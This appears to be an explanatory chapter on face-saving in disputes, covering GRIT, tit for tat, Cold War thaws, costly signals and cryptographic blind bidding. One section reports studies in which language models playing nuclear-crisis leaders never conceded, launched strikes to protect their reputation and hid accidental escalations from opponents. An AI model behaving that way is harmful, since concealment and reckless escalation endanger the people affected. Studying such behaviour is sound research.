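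Constructive ambiguity should therefore work best when nobody has to act on the unclear point soon, which keeps q low. It should also work better if cooperation makes the deal more valuable in the meantime. If cooperation adds 2 for each side, the deal is worth signing as long as q is below 75%. It also helps if someone has the authority to settle what the wording means, because leaders can then yield to that authority, as they would to a court. If this reduces L from 8 to 3, signing is better than fighting even when the point is certain to come up.

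The Hainan letter easily meets the condition about time, and the memorandum on Hormuz fails it. Northern Ireland shows that a deal can survive an early test if peace has become valuable enough to both sides. Postponement is also safer if neither side gains from the wait. Resolution 242 had no deadline, but war still followed. Israel already held the land, so every year of delay favoured Israel and gave Egypt and Syria more reason to fight.

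This account is easy to fit to famous cases after the fact. Researchers could test it more fairly by recording, from the text alone, how soon each vague clause requires action, what benefits the deal brings in the meantime and who can interpret the clause. They could then compare how often vague and precise clauses lead to disputes within the same agreements, which would partly control for harder conflicts producing vaguer deals. If vague clauses with short deadlines and no interpreter lasted as long as the others, the account would be wrong.

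The calculation also assumes that the people who accept the risk understand it. Negotiators usually know which points they have left open, but their publics may hear only that their side has won. Leaders who claim victory in this way increase L, because they will have more to take back if an open point comes up. Trimble knew that the arms clause had no starting date, so he needed Blair's letter. Many of his voters felt cheated when the IRA kept its weapons, and in 2005 he lost his seat in Parliament to Paisley's party.

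## Can small announced steps reverse an escalation?

All the methods described so far require the two sides to agree on something, even if only a sentence that each interprets differently. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin without any agreement, called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT). One side announces that it intends to reduce tension and then takes a series of small conciliatory steps, inviting the other side to respond to each one.

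Osgood saw hope in the arms race because he thought governments that responded reliably to hostile moves might also respond to friendly ones. He told a meeting at Harvard that every move in the Cold War brought a matching military reaction, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961).

### Osgood's procedure

A government that follows GRIT should:

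1. announce publicly that it is starting a deliberate policy of reducing tension,
2. announce each step before taking it, and then take it on schedule,
3. choose steps that the other side can check,
4. invite a response without demanding a particular one,
5. continue for a considerable time even if no response comes,
6. keep the ability to retaliate, and answer any exploitation in proportion, and
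7. take larger steps as the other side matches the earlier ones.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes two further rules from Osgood's book. The steps should cover science, culture, trade and law as well as weapons, and the opponent should not be able to predict them before they are announced. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* describes steps small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. By 1980 Osgood had a list of ten criteria. Bidgood says they emphasized protecting the initiator much more in case the other side cheats.

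Announcing conciliatory steps in advance helps protect the initiator's reputation. Suppose a government says in January that it will withdraw a brigade in March, and its rival makes a threat in February. Observers know that the government planned the withdrawal before the threat, so they have little reason to think the threat caused it. If the government had said nothing until March, the withdrawal would have looked like a retreat. The government can also show resolve by retaliating proportionately while the conciliatory steps continue. An advance announcement gives less protection when the plan itself follows a military defeat or an economic crisis, because observers may conclude that the government had no choice.

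### Why tit for tat can get stuck

The best-known rival to GRIT is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. It does well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better by cooperating than by fighting.

Suppose governments A and B each choose between restraint and pressure every year. If both show restraint, each gets 3. If both apply pressure, each gets 1. If only one applies pressure, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both applied pressure last year, and B now plays tit for tat. The table gives A's payoff first.

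| Year | A also plays tit for tat | A shows restraint for one year, then plays tit for tat | A shows restraint for two years, then plays tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both press: 1, 1 | Only B presses: 0, 5 | Only B presses: 0, 5 |
| 2 | Both press: 1, 1 | Only A presses: 5, 0 | Neither presses: 3, 3 |
| 3 | Both press: 1, 1 | Only B presses: 0, 5 | Neither presses: 3, 3 |
| 4 | Both press: 1, 1 | Only A presses: 5, 0 | Neither presses: 3, 3 |
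| Total after ten years | 10, 10 | 25, 25 | 27, 32 |

If A and B both play tit for tat, each keeps punishing the other for the previous year's punishment. A single friendly gesture from A doesn't end the quarrel. B returns it a year later, just as A is punishing B for not cooperating the year before, and from then on one cooperates while the other punishes, switching roles each year. Two years of restraint by A are enough, because A is still cooperating when B responds.

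B may never respond, however. If A planned three years of restraint and B applied pressure throughout, A would get 7 over the ten years instead of 10, and B would get 22. A stands to gain 17 if B plays tit for tat and to lose 3 if it doesn't, so the attempt is worthwhile if the chance that B does so is above 15%. If A would also lose 8 in reputation from a failed attempt, the chance would have to be above 39%. Smaller steps would reduce A's loss if B doesn't respond.

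In Osgood's procedure, the initiator keeps taking friendly steps if the rival ignores them but retaliates if the rival takes advantage of them. The game cannot represent the difference between these two responses.

*Don't Look Back in Anger* identifies another weakness of tit for tat. In standard models, both players know the history of the game, but in real conflicts each side may believe that the other started it. Each then sees its own pressure as justified retaliation and compromise as backing down to a bully. A government using GRIT can act without first settling who was to blame.

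Neither strategy works on a government that prefers no agreement. In May 1955, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty. But in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista concluded from declassified documents that the US government did not want one.

### Lindskold's experiments

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold led much of the laboratory work on GRIT, using versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In one experiment, 96 people played against a simulated opponent who cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and all the time in the last ten. In the rounds between, the opponent either carried on as before or announced a conciliatory strategy and followed it, with some retaliation. The results supported the prediction that the announced strategy would produce more cooperation, even among players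 who chose second and could safely exploit the opponent.

Another experiment compared two wordings of the announcement. After ten rounds, some of the 48 players received a note saying that the opponent would cooperate if they did. Others received one saying that the opponent would cooperate, because that was how both could earn the most points. A third group got no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one increased it more, especially in the last ten rounds, when the opponent always cooperated. This supports Osgood's advice to begin without waiting for a promise.

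Retaliation seems to work best when it is proportionate. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976), 60 women threatened a simulated opponent with a ten-point penalty. When a player imposed the penalty, the opponent took 0, 5, 10 or 20 points in return, and later began sending honest promises to cooperate. At first, players who had lost ten points responded to these promises more cooperatively than those who had lost five or twenty. In a later experiment with 120 players, adding tit for tat to GRIT brought no advantage.

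In these games the opponent followed a script and the players could lose only points. The experiments measured how much people cooperated, not whether they thought a conciliatory opponent was weak, so they are better evidence that GRIT can prompt cooperation than that it protects the reputation of the side using it.

### The Kennedy experiment

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union in a speech at American University in Washington. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the thaw that followed "the Kennedy experiment".

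Moscow turned off its radio jammers so that Russians could hear the speech on Voice of America, according to The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance* (2014). On 11 June it dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and Washington then stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation to the United Nations. Khrushchev halted production of strategic bombers on 15 June. Five days later the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, which the United States had proposed in 1962. In August they signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

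The thaw was slowing by the autumn, before Kennedy's assassination in November. Etzioni thought American officials had become worried about rising public hopes, objections from West Germany and the coming election year. The Soviets were also offering initiatives of their own. Washington had to answer them or spoil the new mood, and it risked losing control of the process. A government that begins GRIT cannot count on controlling the pace once its rival joins in.

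Kennedy was probably not deliberately following Osgood. According to the Belfer Center account, he knew Osgood's book. But Bidgood found that the copy listed in Kennedy's papers came from a man in Ann Arbor, and its presence there does not prove that Kennedy read it. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

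The steps were also not purely unilateral. American University's *Norman Cousins* describes how the magazine editor carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev before the speech, and Russia Matters notes that informal consultations preceded some of the steps. Both leaders also had recent reason to fear nuclear war. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, explains Cold War arms control less flatteringly, as a way for the two superpowers to contain challenges to their joint dominance. A test ban would have served that purpose by making it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons.

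These explanations show why both governments wanted a thaw, but they do not explain its timing very well. The Soviet responses began within a day, and agreement on the communications link came suddenly after months of delay. The speech probably set off a series of exchanges that both sides were already prepared to make.

### Nineteen months without an answer

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, gave GRIT a much harder test. That July he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States did the same. He renewed the moratorium several times, and it lasted until February 1987. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) reports that the United States carried out more than 20 tests in those 19 months.

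American officials had several reasons for refusing to join:

- They remembered that Khrushchev had begun a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later.
- They could not verify that the Soviets had stopped.
- They thought the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests, while the United States was still developing new weapons.
- Some suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for defences against missiles.

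Gorbachev also wrote to Reagan only a day before the public announcement, which officials took as a sign that he wanted publicity rather than agreement. The White House then hurriedly invited Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada, which the Soviet news agency called a distraction.

Osgood had advised against demanding a specific response, but Gorbachev's moratorium called for an end to American tests. The political scientist Alexander George thought the offer too conditional to count as GRIT. In March 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban--as Long as U.S. Refrains* reported that Gorbachev had promised to hold off only until the next American explosion. But he renewed the moratorium in May and August even though the Americans kept testing.

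By the end of 1986, Soviet officials had lost patience and proposed resuming nuclear tests after the first American test of 1987 (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986). When the Soviet government announced this, a White House spokesman called it irrelevant to American policy, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet N-tests to resume* (1986).

The moratorium was not a complete failure. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing. In 1988 they ran a joint verification experiment, and in 1990 the two governments ratified two testing treaties from the 1970s. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped to revive the subject. They also cite earlier research by Collins arguing that Soviet persistence despite American refusals had begun to reduce Western suspicion. But Washington had wanted better verification all along, so it may have pursued these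 talks without the moratorium.

In a later and much faster exchange, President George H. W. Bush announced on 27 September 1991 that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines, whether or not Moscow responded. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Some of his officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, but the cuts promised to save money during an economic crisis. The Warsaw Pact had already dissolved, and the two countries had signed a major arms treaty in July. The exchange therefore shows that unilateral steps can work quickly between governments on good terms, but it is much weaker evidence that they can break a deadlock.

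### What caused the larger thaw?

To look beyond single episodes, researchers collect news reports of what governments did to each other and score each action from hostile to friendly. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), the political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman used such event data on the United States, the Soviet Union and China to simulate how the three would respond to different strategies. The most effective was a progressive form of GRIT, in which the initiator steadily increased its cooperation. An extended form also produced a trend towards cooperation, but only while the unilateral steps continued.

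Goldstein and Freeman described Gorbachev's policy as a "super" version of GRIT but did not test statistically whether his initiatives had caused the thaw. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff pointed out this gap in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*. They extended a set of event data to cover 1948 to 1989 and compared three explanations for the more cooperative Soviet policy. Gorbachev's arrival in office had the largest effect. It also made unilateral initiatives possible, but hostile actions cancelled out the initiatives' effect. American pressure in the early 1980s seemed to matter less than the change of leader.

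This is weaker evidence against GRIT than it may seem. The three hypotheses concern why Soviet behaviour changed, whereas Osgood's theory is mainly about how the other side responds. Gorbachev also began his initiatives so soon after taking power that the effects of the two are hard to separate statistically.

Other scholars, such as Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), argue that economic decline pushed Moscow towards retreat. Decline can explain why Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the Cold War, but it does not explain why he kept up an unanswered moratorium for 19 months. Suri (2002), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, concludes that any persuasive account must include both the leaders and the economic and social changes around them. If so, GRIT may have been Gorbachev's method but not the main reason it succeeded.

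### Steps that are too cheap or too dangerous

The main objection to GRIT is that a safe step proves nothing, because a hostile government could take the same step to make its rival relax. But the rival could exploit any step risky enough to convince it. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the problem as finding signals "costly enough to be credible, but not too costly to risk sending".

Andrew Kydd showed when a government can credibly signal that it is trustworthy. In his model, a trustworthy government wants lasting cooperation, while an untrustworthy one wants to win its rival's trust and then cheat. Reassurance is possible if the trustworthy government will risk more for cooperation than the untrustworthy one will for a chance to cheat.

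As a simplified example, suppose lasting cooperation is worth 20 to a trustworthy government, and a chance to cheat is worth 8 to an untrustworthy one. Both think there is a 20% chance that the rival will respond well to a conciliatory step. The step is then worth up to 0.2 × 20 = 4 to the trustworthy government, but only 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 to the untrustworthy one. If the step means giving up 3, only the trustworthy government would take it. Both would take a step that meant giving up 1, so it would not distinguish them, and neither would take one that meant giving up 5.

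In general, a step with cost c is convincing if

pU < c < pT,

where p is the chance of a good response, T the value of cooperation to a trustworthy government, and U the value of a chance to cheat to an untrustworthy one. This also gives a reason for enlarging the steps. If early successes raise p to 60%, an untrustworthy government would pay up to 4.8 for the rival's trust, so a step that cost 3 would no longer prove anything. The initiator would need to take one that cost between 4.8 and 12.

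The American response to Gorbachev fits this fairly well. Officials dismissed the moratorium partly because they thought he was giving up little. Time reported that the administration began to listen in December 1985, when he offered to admit American inspectors if both countries stopped testing. Opening secret military sites would have been risky for a government that planned to cheat. Kydd argues that Gorbachev won American trust only through sacrifices such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. But in December 1987, before he had completed either withdrawal, the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, so they could cooperate on something important without that much trust.

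Kydd's condition can fail as the stakes grow. If gaining the rival's trust eventually created an opportunity to cheat worth 25, an untrustworthy government would give up more for that opportunity than a trustworthy one would give up for cooperation, so no step could distinguish them. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler similarly objects that nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner who kept its word on small matters will do so on large ones.

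A step that requires sacrifice can win trust but damage a reputation for resolve, since a weak government might make the same concession because it has to. Collins (1999), in *Reply*, argues that the Reagan administration accepted Gorbachev's concessions without reciprocating and attributed them to its own tough bargaining. In the 1990s, many Russians felt that the West had betrayed them by taking their cooperation for granted. According to Collins, extreme politicians exploited this resentment, and moderates came under pressure to oppose NATO's expansion and delay ratifying the START II arms treaty.

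## What do AI systems do when settling means giving ground?

The evidence so far concerns people, who can feel humiliated and answer to voters and colleagues. Researchers have begun to run similar disputes with large language models, AI systems such as GPT and Claude that learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing. Some experiments use the models as parties to a dispute and others as mediators.

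### A nuclear crisis without concessions

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries in a crisis. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which newer versions have since replaced. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, totalling 21 games and 329 turns.

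On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then signaled what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Eight of them gave ground. The mildest of these were symbolic gestures of restraint, and the next mildest was to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire.

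No model chose any of the eight options. The most accommodating action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 45 choices, about 7%. Models sometimes used less force than before, but they never offered the opponent anything.

Threats rarely made the opponent de-escalate. It did so after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, the mildest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. After one side had used nuclear weapons, the opponent de-escalated even less often, though Payne gives the rate as 18% in one place and 14% in another.

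The models often explained their choices in terms of reputation. In one game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that the two sides were in an extremely dangerous spiral, but that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". It chose to launch several nuclear strikes.

Models also treated an opponent's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline, and it lost all four against other models. Claude called it a systematic bluffer and pressed harder. The same inference makes concessions damaging in the Bayesian account, and in both cases it can be wrong. In a game with a 12-turn limit, Claude took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

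The models also passed up an honest excuse. The game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one, told only the side that had taken it, and prompted that side to consider revealing the accident. This happened on 46 turns, but no model ever told its opponent that the action was unintended, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. An opponent might not have believed the excuse, since anyone can claim an accident, but offering it would have given both sides a reason to de-escalate.

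### What the rules rewarded

Payne suggests two explanations for the missing concessions. Training may have left the models able to escalate but not to capitulate, or they may reason that any concession would ruin their reputation. A third possible explanation, based on the game's rules and prompts, is that the models had little to gain by conceding.

On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A game ended when one side's lead was large enough, when a side surrendered, when both launched all-out nuclear war, or when time ran out, in which case the side with more territory won. If both sides pulled back on the same turn, the game continued. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and destruction did not count directly against the winner. For a model that cared only about winning, no settlement could be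 better for both sides than fighting, so the game was not a true reputational deadlock.

The prompts also described retreat as disastrous. In one scenario, allies had said they would reconsider their commitments if the leader backed down. In two others, the declining power learned that backing down would set off a cascade of challenges around the world. Claude made its remark about rivals worldwide in one of these two, so it was partly repeating its instructions. In a fourth, losing would embolden the opponent and weaken alliances. The remaining three involved a winner-takes-all contest for minerals, an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. In the leaders' biographies, one leader worried about appearing weak, and the other had staked his reputation on challenging the established order.

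Payne responds to the charge of priming by arguing that different models played very differently when given the same roles and scenarios. This is good evidence that the models differ, but instructions they all received could still explain why none of them conceded.

The game also offered none of the usual forms of cover, such as a mediator, a private channel or a joint settlement that both sides could accept at once. Payne describes the signals as the only means of communication within a turn, but under the detailed rules, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn. Signals were also unreliable. Gemini's actions matched its signals half the time. Claude's matched 84% of the time at low levels of force, but in the middle range, where nuclear threats began, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. An opponent would have had little reason to trust the announced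 conciliatory steps that GRIT requires.

The sample is also small. Even if concessions occurred in one game in ten, there would be an 11% chance of seeing none in 21 games. The experiment is good evidence that these models rarely volunteered a concession when the rules punished it and the prompts warned against it, but it provides little evidence about what they would have done with a face-saving way out.

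One game came close to a peaceful outcome. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game ran for the full 40 turns. One side slowly lost territory throughout and put up with it. It seems a model may tolerate a small loss that it would never choose from a list of concessions.

### Do other simulations end the same way?

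A small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggests that whether AI models escalate a conflict depends partly on their goals. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

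League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their design differed from Payne's in both the goals and the form of the moves. They therefore propose running one model in one scenario a few hundred times, varying those two factors separately.

The models' training data may be another cause. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than ending a war or living with defeat. Governments also exaggerate their resolve in public, while officials usually express their doubts in private, where they do not become training data. Secret concessions should add to this imbalance, although the Cuban missile trade is now thoroughly documented. This explanation and League and Dawson's could both be true, since a model might have learned to escalate but do so mainly when instructed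 to win.

A much larger test shows how unstable the models' choices can be. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 76 escalation scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne used. ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Both are Chinese models. Gemini chose not to escalate 58% of the time. When Jensen and colleagues gave a model the same prompt five times, with the options in random order, it gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. A handful of games therefore cannot establish how a model tends to behave. The mildest option in the benchmark was "no escalation", so the models had no way to make a concession.

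How a scenario describes the dispute also affects how models behave. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight models tested in a game about sovereignty over Greenland escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a London defence institute, describes simulations in which decisive victories were rare and most games ended in stalemates, pauses or coercive bargaining. Payne's games could not end in such a draw because every game had a winner under the rules.

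Some models have even been too accommodating. Payne cites an earlier study, with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, of nearly 32,000 choices in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's models kept cooperating with hostile opponents despite heavy losses. They had no allies to impress and no warnings about backing down, which may be why they cooperated more readily.

### When every party is an AI

The results for ordinary legal disputes are very different from those for nuclear crises. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to play all the parties and the mediator in 330 real civil disputes from a database run by China's Supreme People's Court. The mediator proposed a solution, the parties bargained over it for up to five rounds, and the mediator produced a final version. A mediation counted as successful only if every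 party accepted.

Without special instructions, the parties settled 82% of the time. Chen and colleagues then told either one party or all of them to bargain in a particular style.

| Instruction | Success, one party instructed | Success, all instructed | Satisfaction out of 100, all instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 55 |
| Compete | 29% | 11% | 35 |
| Avoid the conflict | 54% | 37% | 45 |
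| Accommodate the others | 88% | 97% | 53 |
| Compromise | 95% | 99% | 59 |
| Collaborate | 93% | 99% | 61 |

One competitive party was enough to block most settlements, even with a mediator. This fits League and Dawson's suspicion that an AI agent's instructions matter more than a general reluctance to concede. A company that told its agent to win could cause a deadlock that the same model would otherwise have avoided. Accommodating parties almost always settled but were less satisfied than collaborating ones, so a high settlement rate may hide concessions that the agent's principal would regret.

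Chen and colleagues also rewrote the disputes to emphasise different causes. Success fell to 36% when the new version stressed someone's misconduct, but was 68% when it stressed an outside cause, such as a natural disaster or a change of policy. A party can share the losses from a flood without admitting wrongdoing, so we would expect this difference if blame made it harder to concede. But misconduct might also change what a fair settlement would be, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

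Legal experts compared 20 of the simulated mediations with versions that other experts reconstructed, and judged the two sets about equally good on most points. This suggests the dialogue is realistic, but the satisfaction scores are less trustworthy because they agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. In the main experiments, AI parties often accepted a mediator's proposal, but every case included a mediator, so the experiments don't show whether the parties would have refused the same terms from an opponent.

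### An AI mediator in an angry dispute

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, compared disputes with and without a mediator. They recruited 164 people to play an online seller, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. The buyer had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and claimed to have received the wrong one. Each side had posted a bad review of the other. The two sides had to settle the refund, the reviews and whether anyone would apologise. Another AI mediated some disputes, an untrained person recruited online mediated others, and the rest had no mediator.

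This dispute involves face more directly than most, since the reviews are public and apologising means admitting fault. In one example with a human mediator, the seller agreed to a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey. The AI buyer accepted but refused to apologise unless the seller admitted a mistake. The seller ended the talks, writing that loyal customers would see what kind of person the buyer was, and the buyer walked away. The talks failed over who was at fault, even though the two had agreed on the refund and the return.

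The AI mediator could offer ways around this. One proposal combined a return and a refund with "neutral resolution updates" from both sides, so neither would have to call its own review false. The AI suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators, even though both kinds of mediator could see which issues each side cared about most.

Sellers also expressed less negative emotion after the AI mediator spoke. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average fell from 0.24 to 0.18, while the human mediators produced no significant change. Another AI model rated these emotions, and its ratings matched those of human raters moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness, so the result is most convincing for anger.

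Calmer sellers did not clearly settle more often. The dispute ended without agreement in

- 26 of 55 cases with an AI mediator (47%),
- 32 of 59 cases with no mediator (54%), and
- 29 of 50 cases with a human mediator (58%).

These differences were not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval for the gap between AI and human mediators runs from 8 points in favour of the humans to 30 points in favour of the AI, so the experiment was too small to rule out either a large benefit or a modest harm. The AI mediator seemed to help the two sides find more valuable deals when they cared about different issues, but the evidence was marginal (p = 0.056).

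Hale and Gratch cite earlier studies with similar results. Outside raters preferred an AI's mediation messages to those of novice humans, and human mediators who acted more as an AI would have advised got better outcomes. None of these comparisons involved experienced mediators. They also don't show whether people conceded because the mediator let them save face, or because it calmed them down or found a better deal.

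### The experiment that is missing

AI systems accept settlements in some disputes and refuse even symbolic concessions in others, and their instructions seem to explain much of the difference. None of these experiments offered an AI party the same terms with and without a face-saving device, so they do not show whether such a device would change its decision.

A direct test would need a dispute in which both sides did better by settling than by fighting, and rules that let them end it together. One group of AI agents would receive a set of terms as the opponent's demand. Other groups would receive the same terms as a mediator's proposal, through a private channel, or as a series of matched steps. In half the games, the agents' future opponents would see who had conceded. If a mediator's proposal raised acceptance only when future opponents were watching, the likely reason would be reputation.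 If it raised acceptance equally whether or not they were watching, the agents might be treating a mediator's terms as fair.

The experimenters would also need to vary whether the prompt warns that backing down looks weak, since Payne's models may have been repeating that warning. With 200 games per version, a rise in acceptance from 30% to 45% would be about three times the standard error, and so unlikely to arise by chance. Finally, the future opponents should estimate the conceding agent's resolve and then bargain with it, because a mediator might persuade an AI agent to yield without persuading anyone else that the agent was still resolute. Similarly, the excuses that worked on the Japanese and Chinese publics at home did little to impress the other side.

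## Can negotiating software reveal the agreement and nothing else?

An opponent can refuse an offer and still learn from it. If a buyer offers 70 and the seller says no, the seller knows that the buyer would pay at least 70 and can bargain up from there. Each side therefore has a reason to wait for the other to make the first reasonable offer. Human mediators can carry offers that leaders later disown, but the other side still hears them. Software can compare two positions privately and keep both hidden if they are incompatible.

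AI agents may be especially alert to what offers reveal, because they can be instructed to look for it. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests AI negotiators by having a language model play a buyer. The prompt instructs the model to infer the seller's hidden characteristics from price movements and language, and never to reveal its reservation point, the highest price it would pay.

### Blind bidding

Gertner and Miller (1994) noted in *Settlement Escrows* that many lawyers resist being the first to propose a settlement because they fear it will make their case look weak. A reasonable offer can also lead a plaintiff who was thinking of dropping the case to carry on, and the plaintiff may then spend more on looking for evidence.

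Under one proposal, each side sends a figure to a neutral agent, such as the clerk of the court. If the defendant offers more than the plaintiff demands, the court imposes a settlement halfway between the two. Otherwise the agent reveals nothing, including whether either side made an offer. A defendant who made no offer therefore learns nothing about the plaintiff. But one who offered 50 can infer from the silence that the plaintiff probably wants more, so the procedure reduces what the parties reveal without eliminating it.

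An invented example shows how much an escrow can save in their model. A plaintiff knows what a claim is worth, but the defendant knows only that it is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100. Preparing the case costs each side 5, and a trial costs each another 10. In ordinary bargaining, a plaintiff who asked early for a modest sum would reveal a weak claim and invite a lower counteroffer, so nobody settles early. Just before trial the defendant offers 10, and the 20% of plaintiffs with claims worth less than 20 accept. Each side spends an average of 13 on legal costs. With an escrow, those same plaintiffs can settle at once for 25, which the defendant will pay to avoid legal costs. Another 20% settle just before trial, and each side's average falls to 10.

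*Settlement escrows* (2004), a laboratory test of the idea, found significantly higher settlement rates with an escrow when the two sides had different information. But even suggesting an escrow can make a side look weak, because escrows help people with weak cases most. Gertner and Miller therefore wanted courts to provide one in every case, so that neither side would have to suggest it.

Commercial services call this kind of procedure blind bidding. *Online Dispute Resolution*, a 2015 report by the Civil Justice Council in England, describes Cybersettle, an American company said to have handled over 200,000 claims. New York City used it for a backlog of personal injury cases and reportedly settled 66% of the submitted claims within 30 days. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those claims would have settled anyway.

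The Law Gazette reported a smaller success in an English online court, where a dispute over about £2,000 in course fees had lasted three months and telephone mediation had failed. A mediator then introduced the parties to a blind-bidding tool and said they settled within an hour of first using it. The tool's algorithms learn how each party bids and nudge both towards a deal, so the parties have to trust whoever runs it with their secret bids.

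### Checking for an overlap without an intermediary

Secure multiparty computation is cryptography that lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs while revealing only the result. It can replace the trusted agent. Suppose a buyer will pay at most 80, a seller will accept no less than 60, and prices are multiples of 10 up to 100. The two can check for an overlap as follows:

1. The buyer makes a list with one entry for each price. It writes 1 for every price it would pay, from 10 to 80, and 0 for 90 and 100.
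2. The buyer encrypts each entry separately, so that only it can decrypt them, and sends the list to the seller. The encryption mixes in random numbers, so the seller cannot tell the 1s from the 0s.
3. The seller takes the entry for its own minimum, 60, and adds an encrypted zero. Some encryption schemes, such as Paillier encryption, allow people to add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The entry still contains a 1, but the buyer can no longer recognise which one it was.
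4. The seller returns that single entry. The buyer decrypts it, finds a 1 and tells the seller that their ranges overlap.

The buyer has learned that the seller's minimum is 80 or less, and the seller has learned that the buyer's maximum is 60 or more. If the entry had contained a 0, the buyer would have learned that the minimum was above 80, and the seller that the maximum was below 60.

This simple version is safe only if both sides follow the instructions. A dishonest buyer could write 10 in the entry for a price of 10, 20 in the entry for 20, and so on. The entry that came back would then be the seller's exact minimum. To prevent this, the seller can demand a zero-knowledge proof that every entry is either 0 or 1. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

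### Agents on personal devices

*Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) presents a system for negotiating insurance and business purchases, with agents that run on their users' own devices instead of a company's servers. The agents use Paillier encryption to check whether their price ranges overlap, and they stop at once if the ranges don't. The check takes 120 milliseconds on a powerful device.

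If the ranges overlap, the agents exchange ordinary offers. Each offer comes with a zero-knowledge proof, produced in 80 milliseconds, that it lies within its maker's limits. When the two offers are almost equal, the agents settle on the midpoint. In simulated negotiations based on public price data, they succeeded 87% of the time. Removing the overlap check lowered that rate by 8 points, but the check stops hopeless negotiations before they start, so it may raise the success rate without producing more deals.

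The system also relies on trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that keeps a program and its data separate from the rest of the device. The hardware issues a report containing a fingerprint of the program's code. Each agent checks the other's fingerprint against a public registry to confirm that it is an approved program. This adds 45 milliseconds per negotiation. But both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could expose their limits. The report also cannot show whether a principal gave its agent a true limit.

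Roy and Singh acknowledge a more basic weakness, that each agent still sees the other's offers. A quick reply suggests the terms are acceptable, and large concessions followed by smaller ones suggest an agent is close to its limit.

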